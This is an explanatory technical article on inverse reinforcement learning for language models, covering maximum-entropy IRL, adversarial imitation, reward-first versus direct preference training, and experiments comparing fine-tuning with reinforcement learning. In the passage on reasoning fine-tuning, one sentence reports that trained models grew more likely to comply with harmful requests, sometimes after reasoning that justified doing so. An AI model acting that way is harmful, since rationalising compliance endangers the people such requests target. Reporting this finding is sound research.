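# Inverse reinforcement learning as an inductive bias for language models

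## Text as behaviour, and how a reward is inferred from it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. An IRL method takes a record of behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would earn high reward. A reward function assigns a number to each action in its situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function and the algorithm finds behaviour that scores well on it.

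Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training on human text normally involves no reward and adjusts the model to make the tokens people wrote as probable as possible. Since 2018, some researchers have instead looked for a reward under which the human text counts as good behaviour, then trained the model to maximise that reward. Whether this extra step helps depends on which rewards the method may choose from.

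### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, which has four main parts: the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a reward function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Text fits this scheme easily. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt together with every token written so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The color of the sky". The policy picks "is", so the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", which is also added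 to the state. Writing stops when the policy produces an end-of-text marker or the text reaches a length limit. A language model is a policy in this sense because it gives the probability of each possible next token given the text so far.

Appending a token never fails and its result is known in advance, so all the randomness in a text comes from the policy. In robotics, the environment can add randomness too, since a wheel may slip, and the robot's designers may not know how often. The state of a text also contains all the earlier tokens. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

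Sun and van der Schaar point out that text generation in general has no counterpart to winning a game, so somebody has to construct the reward from data. The return of a text is then the sum of the rewards along it. Many treatments multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which favours shorter texts. The formulas below use a factor of 1 to simplify the algebra, so a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300.

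### Next-token prediction is behavioural cloning

Suppose the training data consist of demonstrations, texts that the model should imitate. At each position in a demonstration, the policy assigns a probability to the token the human writer chose. Maximum likelihood estimation, or "likelihood training" for short, adjusts the model's parameters to increase the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities across all demonstrations. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, increasing it raises the probability of the demonstrations as whole texts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to an already trained model, with a smaller set of example answers.

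Each position in a human text records a situation and what the person did in it. In research on robot imitation, fitting a policy to such pairs by ordinary supervised learning is called behavioural cloning. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned to steer from human driving in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) also names behavioural cloning as the equivalent of next-token prediction in sequential decision making.

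The identification matters because behavioural cloning has a known gap. The policy is trained only on states that a human writer produced, but when it generates text on its own, it reaches states that it produced itself, including ones that follow from its mistakes. The training objective contains no term for how it should behave in those states. IRL methods are one response to that gap, since a reward can score texts that no human wrote.

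### From a reward to a policy

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of the behaviour that a given reward would produce. The standard model, in which the policy maximises expected return, suits text badly. Barring ties, such a policy would always answer a prompt with the single highest-scoring text, whereas human writers differ from each other and a decent prompt has thousands of acceptable continuations.

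The usual repair is to reward randomness as well. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are; it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. A soft-optimal policy maximises expected return plus entropy, with a weight λ, the temperature, on the entropy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial that treats many learning methods as special cases of one family, give the solution. For text, with λ = 1, and writing s for the text so far, a for the next token and s′ for s with a appended, it comes to three equations:

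Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over all tokens a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is a token's immediate reward plus the value V of the position it leads to. V is a softened maximum of Q over the available tokens, and equals zero once the text has ended. The policy π gives each token a probability that grows exponentially with its Q.

Now multiply the policy's probabilities along a complete text. Each factor is exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). The V(s′) of one step cancels against the −V(s) of the next, and so on down the text, until only the rewards and the value of the starting prompt remain:

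P(text | prompt) = exp(return of the text) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A text whose return is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose return is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable. The formula takes this simple form only because appending a token is deterministic. Dai and Du show that with random transitions, the soft-optimal policy no longer produces the exponential distribution over whole histories.

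The same equations appear in research on text itself. *Reward-augmented maximum likelihood* is a training method that replaces the single correct answer with a distribution of answers, each weighted by the exponential of a quality score. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proves that the method's token-by-token targets are the soft-optimal policy of a deterministic decision process. Later work on language models often penalises the trained policy for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model, rather than from pure randomness. The solution has the same form, except that each text's exp(return/λ) is multiplied by its probability under the reference model.

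### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the computational problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, they used a heuristic that picks one separating that policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This choice reduces to linear programming, and they demonstrated it on small, simple problems.

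A heuristic of this sort works poorly for real people, who are inconsistent. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced it with a probabilistic model. The model describes each path by features, which count things that happen along it, and the reward is a weighted sum of those counts. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, reasoning that any other would express preferences the features don't justify. The result is again the exponential form. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward of the path).

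Soft-optimality also rules out the all-zero reward, because it lets the data count against a bad reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every path is equally probable. For text, this means a model that produces random tokens, and actual human writing has a vanishingly small probability under such a model.

To find the weights, the method makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, has a simple form:

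gradient = average features of the demonstrations − average features of the policy

In an invented example, one feature counts exclamation marks. The demonstrations average 0.2 per text and the current policy averages 1.5, so the gradient for that weight is −1.3. The weight falls, and the soft-optimal policy for the new reward writes fewer exclamation marks. When the averages match on every feature, the gradient is zero and learning stops. The policy's expected return then equals the demonstrator's under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features, even if the inferred weights are wrong. This guarantee doesn't cover qualities that the features leave out.

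Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 100,000 miles of GPS records and a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, which measured the miles on each type of road, at each speed class and lane count, and the number of turns of each kind. They learned a weight for each feature from a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and another IRL model, which assigned probabilities one turn at a time, gave 77.3%. The margin over the other IRL model is small, but it took only 22 weights to predict routes across a whole city, which is the intuition behind the case for simple rewards.

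The rival model's weakness matters here because language models also assign probabilities one step at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first fork, one road goes straight to B, while the other leads to a second fork with two ways on. A model that compares only the best outcome of each turn splits the first fork evenly, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. It can do so step by step because V is log 2 for the road with two ways on and zero for the direct road, which makes the probabilities at the first fork two thirds and one third. In text, a token therefore gets credit for all the good continuations it leaves open.

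### Learning the reward and the policy together

On a road map, computing the policy's average features is fast because many routes share the same segments, so one backward and one forward sweep over the map account for all of them. In text, the state is the entire history, so two different histories never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. The only practical way to estimate the policy's side of the gradient is to sample texts from the policy and average their features. Since each change to the reward also changes the soft-optimal policy, a faithful implementation has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem between reward updates.

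Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way round the inner problem. Their algorithm borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It trains a discriminator alongside the policy, and each takes small steps in turn. In terms of text, one round goes like this:

1. Let the current policy write a batch of texts.
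2. Update the discriminator on a mixture of these texts and demonstrations, so that its output D, a number between 0 and 1, comes closer to the probability that a given token in its context came from a demonstration.
3. Turn the discriminator's score into a reward, r = −log(1 − D).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, keeping the step small, and go back to the beginning.

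A token that the discriminator rates at D = 0.9 earns a reward of 2.30. At D = 0.5 the reward is 0.69, and at D = 0.1 it is 0.11. The policy therefore shifts towards text that the discriminator classifies as human writing. The discriminator then trains on the new output and learns to detect other differences, which changes the reward. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, high for the policy's own samples, so in their notation the reward is −log D.) If training converges, the policy's output matches the demonstrations and the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every token earns the same reward. Dai and Du therefore count the method as learning a policy rather than a reward, because the final discriminator does not recover what the demonstrator was pursuing.

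Ho and Ermon tested the adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from expert policies they had trained on the true reward. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm-movement task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method also needed about as many trial runs as training the experts had. For text, these runs involve generating and scoring many samples, which takes computing time even though the environment itself adds none. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the number of runs, and Wulfmeier and colleagues did so when they applied the method to language models.

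### A reward for every language model

The existence of a reward that explains a language model's output reveals little about the model, because such a reward can be constructed from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model has one token left to write and three to choose from, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the reward of each token is the natural logarithm of its probability, the rewards are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. The soft-optimal policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(reward). Exponentiating the rewards gives back 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which already sum to one, so the policy matches the model's output distribution.

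One can check that no other policy does better on this reward once entropy counts:

| Policy over the three tokens | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.04 | 1.04 | 0 |
| One third each | −1.16 | 1.10 | −0.06 |
| Always the first token | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The same reasoning works for other numbers and for longer texts. Let r(s, a) = log π(a | s) at every position. The value V is zero at the end. One step earlier, it is the logarithm of a sum of probabilities, log 1, which is also zero, and the same holds at each position back to the prompt. The return of a text is therefore its log-probability. Wulfmeier and colleagues give the general relation between reward, value and policy, which for λ = 1 and no discount is r(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) − V(s′). Any choice of V with V = 0 at the end gives a valid reward for the same policy, and V = 0 throughout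 gives the log-probabilities. So the behaviour does not determine a unique reward, and this difficulty arises whenever someone tries to infer a reward from an existing model.

Every language model is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, including one trained on Shakespeare, one trained on shuffled words, and one with random weights. (If a model gives a token zero probability, the reward for that token is minus infinity.) Saying only that a model acts as if it were maximising a reward doesn't rule out any behaviour.

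Maximum-entropy IRL also adds nothing to training if the reward can be any log-probability the model can express, because it is then the same procedure as next-token prediction. Dai and Du give the maximum-entropy gradient for a reward of any form, such as a neural network. It is the average gradient of the return on demonstrations, minus the average gradient on the policy's own texts. When the reward is the model's own log-probabilities, the second average is zero, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. Only the first average remains, which is the gradient of likelihood training.

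Ho and Ermon reached a matching result by studying imitation. They showed that inferring a reward with no restriction on its form, and then running reinforcement learning on it, produces a policy that visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the demonstrator did. This would be perfect imitation if demonstrations were unlimited, but it works badly with a finite sample because the policy must avoid every state and action that happens to be absent from the data, which for text means reciting the training set.

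An adversarial method can still behave differently from likelihood training in practice. It trains on the policy's own output, and it measures the mismatch with the demonstrations in another way, which matters whenever the network cannot match them exactly. Those differences come from the fitting procedure. The reward itself affects what is learned only if something limits what it can be, such as a short list of features, a small network, or a penalty on extreme values. But Ho and Ermon warn that if none of the permitted rewards explains the demonstrator well, the resulting policy will fail to imitate. The 22 road features worked because Pittsburgh's taxi drivers more or less cared about the kinds of road and turn on the list. Ng and Russell expected such descriptions to exist in general because they saw a reward function as the most succinct definition of a task, a claim that The Gradient's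 *Learning from humans* repeats. For human writing, that is a hypothesis about the data that could be false.

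## The argument that a simple reward narrows the search

The case for simple rewards starts from Ng and Russell's claim in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward function is the most succinct, "robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient. For example, a taxi driver's policy specifies a turn at every junction in the city, so closing one bridge makes much of it wrong. The driver's reward may be just a dislike of delay and awkward turns, which still applies after the bridge closes and is enough to work out a new route.

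An inductive bias is a learning method's preference among hypotheses that fit its data equally well. Likelihood training over a flexible class of policies has no preference for behaviour that serves a goal. Two policies that give the training texts the same probability get the same score, even if they behave differently on other texts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a small reward class restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some reward in the class, which excludes most policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used a small class of this kind, weighted sums of features, and Ziebart and colleagues later used the same class.

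### Ten tokens and one number

If every text has exactly ten tokens and each token is a 0 or a 1, an unrestricted policy is a table of the probability that the next token is a 1 after each possible prefix. There is one empty prefix, two prefixes of one token, four of two tokens, and so on up to 512 of nine tokens, so the table has 1,023 free numbers. A reward class in which a text's reward is w times the number of ones in it has one free number, w.

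Suppose 70% of the tokens in the demonstrations are ones. At every position, the reward for a 1 is w higher than the reward for a 0, and the choice doesn't affect the rewards available later. The soft-optimal policy therefore makes a 1 exp(w) times as probable as a 0. The policy fits the demonstrations best when it also generates 70% ones, which gives exp(w) = 0.7/0.3, so w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The model then predicts a 1 with probability 0.7 after every prefix, including prefixes that don't appear in the demonstrations.

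The table does worse with the same data. A hundred demonstrations cover at most 100 of the 512 nine-token prefixes. The table's entries for the other 412 or more don't affect the likelihood of the data, so likelihood training leaves them at their initial values. If a prefix occurs only once, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1 and any other token gets 0, because that maximizes the likelihood of the single observation.

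But the single number helps only if order is irrelevant. Suppose every writer produces 1111111000. Seven tokens in ten are still ones, so w is still 0.85, and the model writes the right text about once in 450 tries. More data does not improve this, whereas the table fits the pattern after one example. A second feature that counts matching neighbouring tokens could make the right text more probable, but it would make 0001111111 equally probable, because the two texts have the same counts on both features. The small class is therefore useful only if someone already knows which features matter.

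In this example, a policy class with one free number, "write a 1 with probability p", makes exactly the same predictions, so nothing so far favours rewards over policies. Rewards have an advantage only when a reward with a short description has a soft-optimal policy with a long one.

Suppose instead that a text earns a large bonus if it contains exactly seven ones, and nothing otherwise. This reward depends only on the finished text, but the policy has to give a probability for each token along the way. If the prefix contains k ones and m tokens remain, the probability of a 1 is close to (7 − k)/m. For a ten-token text, that is 0.7 at the start and 1 after three zeros. Here the policy still has a short formula, but for many problems nobody knows one. An example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip through a network that visits every point once. Anyone can check a proposed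 cycle by following it, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

### The objection from lost information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked whether this gap explains a puzzle in how developers train language models. Their paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, mostly concerns preference data rather than demonstrations. Preference data are pairs of texts for the same prompt, with the one a person preferred marked.

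There are two ways to train a policy on preference pairs. Direct methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, adjust the policy until its own probabilities explain the preferences. Reward-first methods train a separate reward model on the pairs, then train the policy by reinforcement learning on that model's scores. They are more complicated but have repeatedly given better results.

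In theory, training a reward model first should not help. The data-processing inequality, from information theory, implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. A reward model can therefore lose information contained in the human judgements but not add any, and the texts that the policy generates come with no new human judgements. Two common defences of reinforcement learning don't settle the matter. One is that a policy learns to recover from its own mistakes, but a model that can only append tokens has no obvious way to take one back. The other is that rewards are simpler than policies, but developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number.

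Swamy and colleagues turned the objection into a theorem. The reward model assumes that a person prefers text A to text B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A reward difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance. Now suppose that the reward class contains exactly the functions log π(text), one for each policy π that the network can express. The argument has three steps:

1. Direct training finds the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities best explain the preferences.
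2. Reward fitting searches the same functions with the same objective, so it finds the reward log π̂.
3. Reinforcement learning looks for the soft-optimal policy of log π̂. That policy is π̂ itself, since any policy is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities.

Both routes produce the same policy, however many preference pairs there are. The theorem assumes exact optimisation and leaves out the reference model. A second version includes the reference model and shows that reward-first training gives the same result as DPO, provided the policy class contains the best policy.

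The paper also has one theorem about demonstrations, which concerns self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, and *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for this kind of training, describes the procedure. A frozen copy of the policy answers prompts that already have human answers. SPIN then uses DPO's loss to train the policy to prefer each human answer to the generated one. At the end of each round, the trained policy replaces the frozen copy. SPIN thus resembles Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, except that it uses the policy's implied reward in place of a discriminator.

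Swamy and colleagues analysed a version with a linear loss and fresh samples from the current policy. Its gradient is the SFT gradient on the human answers plus a correction from the policy's own answers. The correction averages to zero, as it does in maximum-entropy IRL when the reward is the model's own log-probability, so only the SFT gradient remains. This result requires no assumption about the reward class.

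The theorem does not apply to SPIN as it is used in practice. Its DPO loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. The generated answers also come from the frozen copy, so even a linear correction would stop averaging to zero once the policy had moved. Starting from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that one round of SPIN did about as well as DPO training with 62,000 new examples, and a second round did better than DPO on most of the benchmarks.

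### Why the detour helps anyway

If the theorem held in practice, reward-first training would waste computing time. Swamy and colleagues therefore set up a comparison that matched its assumptions as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Both routes used the same starting SFT model, human preferences and optimiser (DPO), so only the training pairs differed. For the reward-first route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. This is a mild form of reinforcement learning, since the policy generated its samples in one batch at the start.

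OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the summaries. Reward-first training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct training, and the margin barely changed with the amount of preference data. A reward-first round even improved policies that had already gone through direct training on the same pairs. The paper works through five explanations for this and finds each of them incomplete:

| Possible explanation | What bears on it | Outcome |
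|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are worth more in themselves | An argument from information theory | Their labels come from a reward model that saw only the old data |
| Direct training controls the distance from the reference model badly | Both routes used the same penalty | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many samples | Almost no gain |
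| Reward models make better use of varied data | A narrow dataset, with all summaries from the SFT model | Reward-first training still improved the directly trained policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar texts | Accuracy on held-out pairs and on new samples | They did better on both, so unfamiliarity is not the root cause |

The sixth explanation relies on the generation-verification gap. A good summary may be easier to recognise than to write, in which case the reward model has a simpler function to learn than the policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that is soft-optimal for this simple reward. Swamy and colleagues proved that fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning can give the same result as likelihood training restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for a simple subset of rewards. The proof assumes that the reward-fitting step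 picks from this subset, that the reinforcement learning step is exact, and that the restricted solution's own log-probabilities lie in the subset. The two-stage procedure is therefore a practical way to impose a restriction that would be very hard to build into direct training.

But the theorem doesn't show that reward models learn simple rewards. A reward network with as many parameters as the policy can express about as many functions, so counting hypotheses doesn't favor either one. The explanation must also assume that deep networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. There is a good deal of evidence for this tendency in general, but no agreed theory of it.

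Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward can be simpler than a policy, even though each determines the other, because only the translation from policy to reward is easy. A policy's log-probabilities correspond to the forward-looking value Q, and getting from a reward to Q requires solving the planning problem. The formula for exactly seven ones is a small example of such a solution. Direct training has to learn the solution from data.

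The paper tests several predictions of the hypothesis. If judging summaries is easy, a small reward model should be good enough. When used to pick the best of several samples, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. The advantage of reward-first training should also disappear on tasks where generating is no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, it shrank to about one percentage point. Reward-first training gave no improvement when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human reference summary. Generating is no harder than judging in that case, because anyone who could compute the score would have the reference summary and could copy it.

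These tests favour the hypothesis, but less decisively than they might seem to. Any method has less room to excel when summaries are two words long. In the ROUGE-L test, reward-first training could have failed simply because its reward was poor, since a reward model that never sees the reference summary cannot learn the overlap score properly. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, but the experiments showed no sign of this in the available data.

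Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, more directly challenge one part of the explanation, the idea that a policy must learn to write good texts in order to recognise them. They studied implied rewards, which are computed from how much training has changed the policy's log-probabilities relative to a reference model. These often rank texts less accurately than ordinary reward models do. If the need to learn to write were the cause, implied rewards should fail on Hamiltonian cycles, which are easier to check than to find. In an experiment with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, the implied reward told real cycles from false ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, against 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, although the same policy could not generate a single correct cycle. Implied rewards rank answers by how much their probabilities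 have changed relative to the reference model, so a correct answer can rank highly while remaining very unlikely. If training raises its probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its implied reward rises substantially, but the policy will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues argue that implied rewards are weaker because they depend on particular tokens. They trained ordinary and implied reward models to favour answers that agree with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The ordinary models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implied ones fell to about 2%. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which is similar for paraphrases. An implied reward depends on the probability of the exact wording, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. When the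 subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics, implied rewards did as well as ordinary ones or better.

This suggests another cause for some of the advantage of reward-first training, without casting doubt on the advantage itself. The reward may generalise well because it draws on what pretraining has already organised by meaning, and the simplicity of judging may matter less than Swamy and colleagues suppose. The Hamiltonian result is also compatible with their broader claim, since a further round of reinforcement learning might help a policy that can recognise good answers but not write them.

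### From preferences to demonstrations

None of the Pythia experiments used demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to demonstrations, but that doesn't follow automatically. Fitting a reward to preference data is ordinary classification because the dataset includes rejected texts. Demonstration data has none, so an IRL method has to use the policy's own output instead, and that output changes during training. A simple reward that separates human answers from clumsy ones may stop being useful once the policy no longer writes clumsy answers.

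Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) give a formal argument for demonstrations too, in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. They treat a whole answer as one action and aim only for a correct answer, because a mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and has to answer new questions correctly. The learner can assume either that the person who wrote the answers follows a policy from a small known class, or that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a small known class.

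The second assumption is weaker when the demonstrator is always correct. Any small class of policies yields an equally small class of rules, because one can count as correct whatever a given policy might write. The converse is false, since even a single rule that accepts two answers is compatible with infinitely many policies, each splitting the probability between them differently. Modeling the demonstrator requires learning a person's habits of phrasing, which don't matter if the goal is only to give correct answers.

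Joshi and colleagues prove that likelihood training can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers and there are two candidate rules for which are correct. The first rule accepts 101 answers, the second accepts 100, and only one answer is acceptable under both. The demonstrator always gives that answer. A learner that assumes demonstrators choose evenly among correct answers will settle on the second rule, because the observed answer has probability 1/100 under that rule and 1/101 under the first. If the first rule is true, the learner will be right 1% of the time, however much data it gets. A learner that allows uneven choices avoids this failure but can fail on questions it has never seen, since a rule that accepts too much never conflicts with correct demonstrations.

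Their alternative keeps a weight for every candidate rule. It works as follows when the demonstrations are always correct:

1. Give the answer with the most total weight behind it.
2. Look at the demonstration, and discard every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that would have rejected the answer given in step 1.

Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, but the total weight never grows, because the rules supporting the method's answer had at least as much weight as those supporting the demonstrated one. With 1,024 rules that each start at weight 1, the true rule's weight can double at most ten times, so the method makes at most ten mistakes. For some classes of that size, a plain majority vote among the surviving rules makes 511 or more mistakes.

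This result is the clearest support for the inductive-bias argument in the case of demonstrations. It shows that a small reward class can be enough where likelihood training is not, but it is far from a practical training method. The bound on mistakes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so it can reach 32 billion for a reward network with a billion 32-bit parameters. Nobody can store a separate weight for each possible setting of those parameters. The proof also does not cover the adversarial methods that researchers have used on text.

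### What a pretrained network already prefers

A language model uses the same parameters for every prefix, so it is unfair to represent it with a table of 1,023 independent entries. A network trained on the ten-token data would probably move towards 0.7 for every prefix, even if its training involved no reward. This is the strongest reply to the argument for IRL. The explanation in Swamy and colleagues depends on deep networks tending to find simple functions when they learn a reward. Networks have the same tendency when they learn a policy, and it may already favour compact, goal-like regularities.

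Pretraining strengthens the reply. People write to persuade, explain or solve something, so tracking a writer's aim may be the most efficient way to predict the next word. Testing whether models represent authors' goals requires experiments on their internals and behaviour. If they do, likelihood training on a few thousand examples may only need to select a goal the model can already represent.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers fine-tuned models by likelihood training on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions included the intermediate reasoning, with false starts and checks. The strongest model, Qwen3-14B-Base, improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on a set of mathematics problems, from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions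 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming tasks. Training on varied mathematics problems without the long reasoning lowered the mathematics score to 74.8%. Methods such as trying something, checking it and going back apparently transferred from Countdown to the other tasks.

Weaker models trained on the same long-reasoning data improved little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that these models copied the length of the reasoning without the procedure behind it. On this evidence, likelihood training can teach a model something general if the base model is strong enough. But a procedure for solving problems isn't yet a goal, and the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that learned the procedure from Countdown from one that already had it. Models that learned from long reasoning also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after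 producing reasoning that justified it.

The reply weakens the case for IRL most when the base model is strong and demonstrations are plentiful. It is weaker against Joshi and colleagues' point about phrasing, because likelihood training still penalises a correct answer for differing from the demonstrator's wording, however simple the network's preferences are.

### When the reward is given

Some of the best-known evidence that rewards improve generalisation comes from experiments where nobody had to infer the reward. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. In a card game called GeneralPoints, the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the training routes used compass directions and the test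 used "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

Both methods continued from the same lightly fine-tuned version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used equal amounts of computation. Results under the unfamiliar rule were:

| Task | Starting model | After further SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
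| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game rows show the share of games solved, and the navigation rows show the share of correct steps. The decline under SFT is more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning, which are modest in the card game.

The comparison needs some care. Reinforcement learning failed completely in the card game without initial SFT, because the base model's rambling answers gave the verifier nothing to score, and it couldn't fix a model that had gone through too much SFT. The verifier also gave written feedback, and the model could try again. Performance under the new rule rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. Most importantly, the verifier used the correct rule of the game. An IRL method has to infer that rule from examples, so Chu and colleagues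 show what a correct simple reward can do once someone has it.

Later work disputes the other half of their title. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure by renaming the moves at test time in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A fine-tuned Qwen model solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

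Varying the names during training raised success on unseen names to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations raised it to at least 97%, and success on the hardest puzzles was 40%, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. However, the Sokoban comparison overstates SFT's advantage. With reinforcement learning, the Llama model reached only 43% on the puzzles it trained on, which suggests the training went badly. On card games with five cards instead of four, the same model did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with SFT (23%).

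How well SFT generalises also depends on how long training lasts. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long solutions to mathematics problems at first lowered scores in other subjects, but many of those scores later rose above their starting point. Someone who stopped after one pass through the data would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. With the number of training steps held equal, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples.

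*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning and SFT with different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's average on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did less well. But reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts per problem. When SFT received as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it nearly caught up. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of attempts, made the two methods about equal. Wrong attempts may help because many of their intermediate steps are sound. The larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods, which helped on other tasks.

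By late 2026, more researchers had come to think that poor generalisation after SFT is largely due to training conditions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, leans towards this view, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap between SFT and RL in models that read images by filtering the training data.

These experiments still relied on rewards, however. The worked reasoning in Lin and colleagues came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on each task, and a verifier had removed its wrong answers. In Hou and colleagues, the mixture that beat reinforcement learning took 90% of its solutions from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Likelihood training can evidently pass on what a reward has taught another model, which is different from finding the goal in human-written text.

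## The first attempts: adversarial and inverse methods for text, 2018 to 2021

Nearly all of the first experiments with inferred rewards for text used small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots, and sentences of 10 to 40 words. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but their training problems recur in later work, and a dispute over their results changed how researchers compare new methods with likelihood training.

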